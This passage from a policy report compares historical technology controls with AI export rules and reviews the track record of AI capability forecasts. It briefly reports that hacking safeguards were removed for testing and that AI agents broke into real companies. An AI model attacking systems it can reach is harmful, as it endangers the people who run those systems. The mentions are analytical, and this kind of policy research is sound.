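Presidents could raise the control threshold fairly easily, but the unit was harder to change. Congress had written MTOPS into a 1997 defence law that required exporters to notify the government of sales and officials to inspect the machines abroad. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The Stanford researchers had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, but the Wassenaar countries did not agree on a replacement until December 2005. Even then, the White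 House did not give Congress all the justification the 1997 law required, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

Compute thresholds for AI have much the same weakness. Progress makes computation cheaper, and people can get around the limit, as computer scientists did by clustering smaller machines and as AI developers can do by distilling or reusing existing models. GAO also complained that officials had based the limits on what was on the market, without deciding which military uses they wanted to prevent. SB 1047 similarly set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, just above what any public model had used.

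An outdated threshold does more damage in AI. A weapons calculation needed roughly the same number of operations in 2002 as in 1992, so an old speed limit on computers mostly caught harmless machines. In AI, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so an old threshold also misses dangerous models. A government can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because raising it spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

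### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume.

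When scientists met at Asilomar, nobody had shown that organisms carrying recombinant DNA were dangerous. The scientists ranked experiments by how risky they seemed and set precautions to match. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and for some experiments required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They also prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins. They bound only institutions that took federal money, although most companies followed them voluntarily.

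Scientists had evidence within a few years because they could safely test the danger they feared. At a high-containment laboratory in Maryland, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe gave mice *E. coli* that carried the DNA of a mouse virus. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although the virus itself infects them easily. At a 1977 meeting, specialists in gut infections concluded that the usual laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ. NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

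The guidelines slowed some research during their strict years. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the American rules required a level of containment that Harvard did not have. Its rivals at the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and finished first. Both methods produced a gene that did the same job, so the rule had slowed one team because of where its DNA came from, with little gain in safety. Still, patients could buy the new insulin by 1982.

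Asilomar is the strongest precedent for acting on a projected danger. The scientists overestimated the risk, but flexible rules limited the consequences to a few years of inconvenience. Some of the conditions that made this possible are missing in AI. One agency paid for much of the research and could enforce its conditions by withholding grants, while AI companies raise private money and compete for customers. Asilomar's organisers also left out deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, which is among the main concerns about AI. The mouse experiment gave a fairly clear answer, while testing one AI model may provide little information about the next.

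### What an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce

American policy on research with dangerous pathogens relies on a forecast for each project. The government began writing this policy after two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets in 2011. The 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" applied to work that could be "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge or products that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A 2017 framework used the same phrase to decide which proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens needed a special review before the health department would fund them. In 2024 the White House combined the two policies and kept the phrase.

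A test like this can cover an experiment that no regulator has thought of. But people can disagree about what a reasonable person would anticipate, and the scientist who wants to do the work usually decides first. In 2022 researchers at Boston University gave the original Covid virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, compared with 100% for the original virus and none for Omicron. The university said the work had not made the original virus more dangerous and needed no special approval. Officials at the government institute that had funded some of the group's research said they should have been told beforehand. Both positions were plausible, because whether the hybrid was more dangerous depended on which virus it was compared with.

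The policy's status is now unsettled. On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 version was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The office missed the deadline and had still not issued a replacement at the start of 2026.

The test would suit some AI experiments better than it suits the training of a general-purpose model. When OpenAI switched off the filters that stopped its models from hacking and tested their hacking ability, someone could reasonably have anticipated that the models would attack whatever they could reach. Reviewers might have asked beforehand about the one service that connected the models to the outside. A training run is harder to review because the developer isn't trying to produce one particular ability and may not know which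 abilities will improve.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Under this rule, called the *general purpose criterion*, a laboratory that develops gas masks may keep a few grams of nerve agent but not a hundred tonnes. The criterion also covers poisons invented later, so the negotiators only had to foresee that chemists would keep inventing them, not which ones they would invent.

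The treaty also has three lists, or schedules, of known agents and ingredients. These mostly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. The lists have gone out of date much faster than the criterion. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and a Russian chemist revealed the programme publicly in the early 1990s, but they were not on the lists. In March 2018 attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. In November 2019 member states agreed to add these agents, the first time they had changed the lists.

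The general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal. But a government hiding only unlisted agents was under much less scrutiny, and the criterion gave inspectors no simple way to find them. The lists could never be complete. Waterworks and factories, for example, use so much chlorine that listing it would be impractical, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns.

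AI makes the criterion more valuable in chemistry itself. In 2022 scientists at a small drug company reported that they had changed software designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. The company did not make any of them, and many would probably have failed in practice. A list of chemicals can't be updated that quickly, but the treaty would cover any of these molecules that someone made as a weapon.

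The comparison holds less well for AI models. A developer can honestly say that it built a model to write software, and a customer can use the same copy to fix a hospital's network or to attack it. The criterion therefore fits Stoica's proposal to regulate uses of AI better than rules for developers. The part about types and quantities may still apply to developers, though. A company that trains a model on thousands of working attacks and removes its safeguards would have to explain which legitimate purpose requires such a model, much as the gas-mask laboratory would have to explain the hundred tonnes.

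### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper with no better method must try keys until one works. Each binary digit (bit) added to the key doubles the work. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but needed a licence for most stronger products. The National Security Agency and the FBI predicted that strong encryption would prevent spies and police from reading the messages of terrorists and hostile governments.

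Key length measures how hard encryption is to break, which is what officials cared about, much more directly than compute measures an AI model's abilities. The 40-bit limit still became outdated quickly because computers got faster. In August 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. At the start of 1997 the government raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys, and it dropped that condition in 1998. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken it around 10²⁰ years.

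The agencies correctly predicted that strong encryption would spread and make interception harder, but they overestimated how much American law could do to prevent it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Anyone could write such software from published mathematics, and the export rules gave foreign customers a reason to buy from non-American companies. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits on commercial products.

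In 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. An attacker could trick a browser and a website into using one, then break it within hours for about $100. The export restriction was still weakening protection for ordinary users long after it had stopped serving any purpose, the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

Export controls on encryption are a precedent for how AI rules can hold back defenders. Barring foreigners from using a model that finds software flaws also bars the foreign engineers who would use it to defend their networks. But training a frontier model requires expensive chips and a skilled team, while in the 1990s a competent programmer could write strong encryption at home. Governments can therefore restrict frontier AI for longer than they could restrict encryption, until other developers catch up or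 someone publishes the weights.

### American export law on AI

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 created a continuing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover (50 U.S.C. 4817). Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. GAO had previously criticised officials for answering similar questions about supercomputers badly or not at all.

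The statute contains no number or capability threshold that could go out of date, but it also doesn't define "emerging". In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI, and then controlled technologies one at a time. In January 2020 it restricted a narrow type of AI software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It placed the software in a temporary category in which a control lapses after a year unless officials extend it.

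The statute also allows "interim controls", which the department invoked against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that officials could instead use the holding category to publish technical limits, once they know which model features worry them. Every developer would then know the limits. A control that expires also requires officials to show that it's still needed, whereas Clinton could not remove the supercomputer controls even when he wanted to.

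The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first American control on models themselves, but it never took effect. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, except for published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. The limit would therefore have risen automatically as open models improved, without the repeated revisions that the limits on supercomputers required.

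This exemption addresses one of GAO's complaints, because officials could have checked what anyone could download instead of guessing what was available abroad. But it is based on availability and does not account for danger. If a company had published a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the rule would have exempted closed models of similar strength. The rule would also have missed the efficient Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

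In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rescission also removed the category that would have covered model weights, so the government had no existing rule to apply when it became worried about Anthropic's models a year later.

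### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry asked for comments by 15 November, but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement (商务部, 2026). Transfers include selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of its owner to a foreign company.

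The draft combines almost every kind of trigger. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, and 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Basis of the control | What the draft covers |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took 10²⁶ operations or more: restricted |
| Size | Models with 2 trillion parameters or more: restricted |
| Rank | Models among the ten most capable in the world: restricted |
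| Training data | Models trained on "important" Chinese data: restricted; on "core" data: banned |
| Measured skill | Agents that reach set scores, for example in planning tasks of 20 or more steps or choosing among 200 or more tools: restricted |
| Purpose | High-performing agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work: banned |
| Function | AI that finds security flaws: restricted; AI that generates malicious code: banned |

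For large models, any one of the first three is enough, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by staying below a single threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but it qualifies by rank, according to 荣. Like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, the rank test adjusts as models improve. But someone has to choose the ranking, and the test could restrict a harmless model that ranks highly and stop restricting a dangerous one once ten others have overtaken it.

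The numbers for agents measure demonstrated ability, unlike those for compute or size. They may become outdated fastest, because a 20-step plan that looks impressive one year can be routine the next. People involved in drafting the list told 玉渊谭天 that officials had already adjusted some of the AI entries to keep up with the industry in the months between the first version and the published one. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. The history of MTOPS suggests the ministry will have to do so often.

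Customers abroad can still use a restricted Chinese model through an app or a programming interface, because no technology leaves China. Installing the model on servers abroad counts as an export, with automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). In June 2026, the United States had published no such distinction for AI models. Mayer Brown points to three earlier Commerce Department opinions that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, so companies were surprised when the department took the opposite view.

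The treatment of open models shows how much of the draft is about keeping valuable technology in China. The ministry excludes technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source releases. 荣 concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real restriction, despite having more than 2 trillion parameters each, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would. Published weights are the hardest to recall and the easiest to misuse, so a government mainly worried about misuse would have restricted open models first.

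The ministry does cite misuse as a reason for controlling AI that writes malicious code, which it says could threaten critical infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the draft came as China and the United States were setting up a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Safety and economic rivalry may both be real motives. Because export controls serve both, their success in keeping a lead is weak evidence that they prevent harm.

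### Which designs aged well

The rules that defined a danger by its purpose or likely result have needed the fewest corrections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon has not changed since 1997, while limits on supercomputer speed sometimes lasted less than a year. But purpose is hard to inspect, and the Novichok programme stayed hidden from inspectors even though it was illegal. Officials could check for listed chemicals and computer speeds, so the treaty's combination of a broad definition and specific lists works better than either would alone.

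Numerical limits did the most harm when people could not easily abandon them. NIH could change any part of its gene-splicing guidelines through a standing committee, and it relaxed them within three years. Presidents could change the supercomputer limit but needed Congress to abandon MTOPS, the metric it was based on. Among current AI laws, the EU's comes closest to the NIH approach because the Commission can revise the threshold itself, while California's officials can only recommend changes.

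The number of suppliers also mattered. Strong encryption was available from dozens of countries, so American limits mostly handicapped American products. NIH, by contrast, could influence nearly every important laboratory through its grants. Frontier AI falls between these cases, since a few companies develop it and the supply of chips is concentrated, but open models are only months behind. A rule that works by denying access is therefore useful only for a short time, and defences need to be prepared during that time.

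These cases support acting early on a projection when officials can easily undo the rule, as they did with gene splicing. They give much less support to writing a number into a statute and expecting it to last. A law for AI could name the results it is meant to prevent, such as a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and use compute or revenue only to decide which developers officials should examine. Someone would still have to judge what a model can reasonably be anticipated to do, and the Boston University dispute is a good reason not to leave that judgment to the developer alone.

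## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical predictions about AI and later published them beside the results. The officials who decided in 1995 which computers were too common to control had no comparable record of earlier forecasts to guide them. Four kinds of forecast matter for regulation.

| What people forecast | Example | What a regulator would use it for |
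|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How many competition maths problems will the best model solve next year? | Judging how fast models are improving in general |
| Dangerous abilities | When will a model match expert virologists? | Deciding which tests and safeguards to prepare, and by when |
| Real-world harm | How likely is a human-caused epidemic in 2028? | Deciding whether a rule is worth its cost |
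| Order of risks | Will hacking or biological weapons become a serious problem first? | Deciding which rule to write first |

Regulators mostly need to know about abilities, harms and their order, but forecasters have had by far the most practice with test scores.

### Test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that he helped create. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they predicted such fast progress. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model solved 50.3%, nearly the score they had forecast for 2025. Steinhardt discussed the result in a talk (Steinhardt, 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*).

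The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They overestimated progress only on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberately altered pictures, which is closer to a test of safety than of ability. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, forecasters on the same platform, Hypermind, badly underestimated MMLU scores again the next year, although the MATH result fell within their range. Some of that error was avoidable, since Steinhardt had said beforehand that their MMLU figure was too low, and forecasters on another site, Metaculus, did better.

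The 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cite also included shorter-term questions. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

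| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of less than 10%, and all four happened. But the same progress in language models produced all four, and Steinhardt's contest had already used MATH and MMLU, so the two studies are closer to evidence of one large surprise than of six separate ones. The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to remove at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

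Forecasts for 2025 were much better. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to predict the best scores a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
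| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath's to 24%, so part of the predicted gain had already happened. The respondents were also unusual, since most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have done well because they had learned from the earlier misses, or because the survey attracted people who expected rapid progress and progress that year was rapid. Their largest miss was on the hacking test, which is the most relevant to regulation of the tests in the table.

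Recent progress has been faster still. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a harder set of research-level math problems. The best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A rule set to take effect at a score of 50% would have seemed remote at launch and become irrelevant within 14 months.

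Extending a trend also fails when progress is uneven. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Models went from 0% on it in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, so many people expected further gains to take years, but o3 scored 76% in December 2024.

### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR, the nonprofit that helped develop if-then commitments, measures progress without depending on any one exam. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For o3 it was around 110 minutes.

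If a horizon *H* doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H* × 2^(*m*/*d*).

If time horizons doubled every seven months, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would grow to about six hours in a year. In May 2026, about a year after o3's release, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours. Doubling every four months would have predicted almost 15 hours, much closer to the measured value. METR (2026) had already found signs of this faster pace in January, when it recalculated the trend with more tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period but 131 days for models released since 2023.

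In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how even a specialist struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so the test had almost run out of difficult tasks.

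The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the date on which a model reaches a given horizon would shift by about five months. An error of this size matters less for planning than for a legal trigger, since a developer whose model measured 30 hours could reasonably argue that the true figure was 13.

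METR released a new version of its tests in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid gains but say the abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

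Results inside AI companies fall further below the trend in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares that trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he extrapolates from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace, so these figures could mean that models can do the job less than two years after they pass the test. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so the delay may be growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

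METR had warned that its numbers don't apply to every kind of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Unlike most such stories, it included many numerical predictions that its authors could check later.

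According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the measurable predictions in the AI 2027 scenario ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted developments would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

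Grades for the AI 2027 scenario depend a good deal on which forecast is compared with actual progress. On METR's time horizons, progress ran at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error. The forecasters also did the grading themselves, although they published their data. In mid-2026 they regraded progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). At 75%, a company would automate its programming in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

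Their forecasts of future dates have changed much more than their grades. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, shifted his estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. Then, within three months, he moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A law takes years to pass and put into effect, so the forecast behind it could easily change twice in that time.

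The scenario also predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Newsroom America reports that the speed-up might be a factor of two. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well they match.

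The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. Contrary to its predictions, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and AI companies were less secure than it assumed. Its writers consider their prediction of public concern about AI their biggest error. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading of eight of its main predictions, rates three on track, four unresolved and one wrong, the prediction that open models would fade. Aschenbrenner had a good sense of the technology but misjudged how many people would have access to it, which determines whether a government can still contain a dangerous model.

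### Dangerous abilities

Biology is the only dangerous field in which researchers have checked forecasts of both a test result and a practical result against what happened, and the forecasts were wrong in opposite directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Most expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them (*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*).

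Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks and a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome.

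| | Median forecast | Virologists' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who didn't. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger. But the forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and those who knew the most about viruses were the least accurate. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% without AI and 16% with it.

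A reasonable explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and that specialists overlooked how much of their skill is manual. Regulators who acted on the test result would have been responding to an ability that did not yet help amateurs. Relying on the forecasts of when a model would pass the test would have led them to start preparing about five years too late.

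Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for other dangers during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for hacking and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which also happened. However, a company may raise a rating because it can't rule an ability out, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Respondents therefore failed to predict a cautious decision by OpenAI, but did not necessarily underestimate what its models had been shown to do.

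### Cars, scans, code and jobs

People have been far too optimistic about when machines would take over whole jobs. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but Tesla did not start even a small paid service until June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was giving 250,000 paid rides a week, all in a handful of American cities.

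Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology was partly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about the effect on radiologists' jobs. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at finding many specific problems, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of such programs. But the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and scans became more common because they became cheaper.

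Amodei's forecast about code had mixed results. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but Google, which had not been slow to adopt AI, put its own share at about half. In May 2025 he made a larger claim, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge this forecast.

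In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate can be misreported as a forecast of job losses, but it covered only what machines might be technically able to do. So the fact that unemployment was below 4% ten years later does not show that the estimate was wrong.

Surveys of AI researchers show the same gap between ability and use. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would do various tasks better than people. The median answer was 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2027 for driving a truck. Chatbots could write a good school essay by 2023, about three years before the median forecast, while driverless trucks still ran on only a few routes in 2025.

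AI researchers' long-range forecasts have changed a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 researchers after ChatGPT's release. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for full automation of all jobs was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than the previous estimate but 69 years later than the forecast for machines outperforming people at every task. According to Sarma and colleagues, the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

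Nobody can score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive until it does, and past predictions give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' answers looked no different from those of amateurs or from earlier predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecasts have shifted more than any particular year.

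### Harm, and which danger comes first

A government needs forecasts of real-world harm for the break-even formula, but almost none of these forecasts have been scored for accuracy. In the virology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. Since o3 had already done so, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5%. When the forecasters in the laboratory study learned its result, their median estimate of the risk of a similar disaster in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

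Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of that is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still about 86% if it is 1.5%.

Some forecasts of harm are more useful because they compare policies. The experts in the virology study thought the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Nobody can score these forecasts either, but a regulator can use them to see which rules the experts expect to work. An error in the baseline also matters less, because the question is how much each rule lowers the risk.

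The clearest failures in forecasting harm are overestimates, including the fears about GPT-2 and about deepfakes in the 2024 election that Casado collected. Revenue is a rare example of a real-world effect that forecasters underestimated. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

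Forecasters in the scored studies were not asked which danger would arrive first, so the evidence on order is indirect. Public debate in 2023 focused on biological weapons, and biology was the first danger to reach "high" on OpenAI's scale, in July 2025. Hacking reached "high" in February 2026 and was the first to reach "critical", in September 2026. By then, AI agents had broken into real companies. The AI Digest's respondents had thought persuasion more likely than biology to reach "high", but OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its scale.

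Hacking probably moved ahead because it needs none of the physical steps that Ball saw as an obstacle to biological weapons. A model that can find and use a software flaw in a test can do nearly the same to a real server. Driverless cars were late for a related reason, as they have to cope with physical streets. This suggests a rough rule for forecasting the order in which dangers will appear: those that need only a computer will follow test scores most closely. The rule rests on few cases, and automated laboratories would weaken it.

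### Whether the errors run one way

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes forecasts of near-term AI progress as consistently too low. This was true for MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, hacking competitions, the virology test and METR's time horizons, but not for SWE-bench, the laboratory trial, the pace of *AI 2027* or most claims about jobs. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models would do on well-defined tests and overestimate how soon this would lead to changes outside those tests. A regulator who adjusted all forecasts in the same direction would therefore make some of them less accurate.

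Even this pattern is less certain than the list suggests, because the forecasts are not a random sample. People remember Musk's forecast about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists because they failed publicly, and have forgotten whoever said at the time that both would take decades. People who worry about AI risk retell the MATH story because progress was faster than forecast. Heads of AI companies, who have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, make many of the most quoted forecasts.

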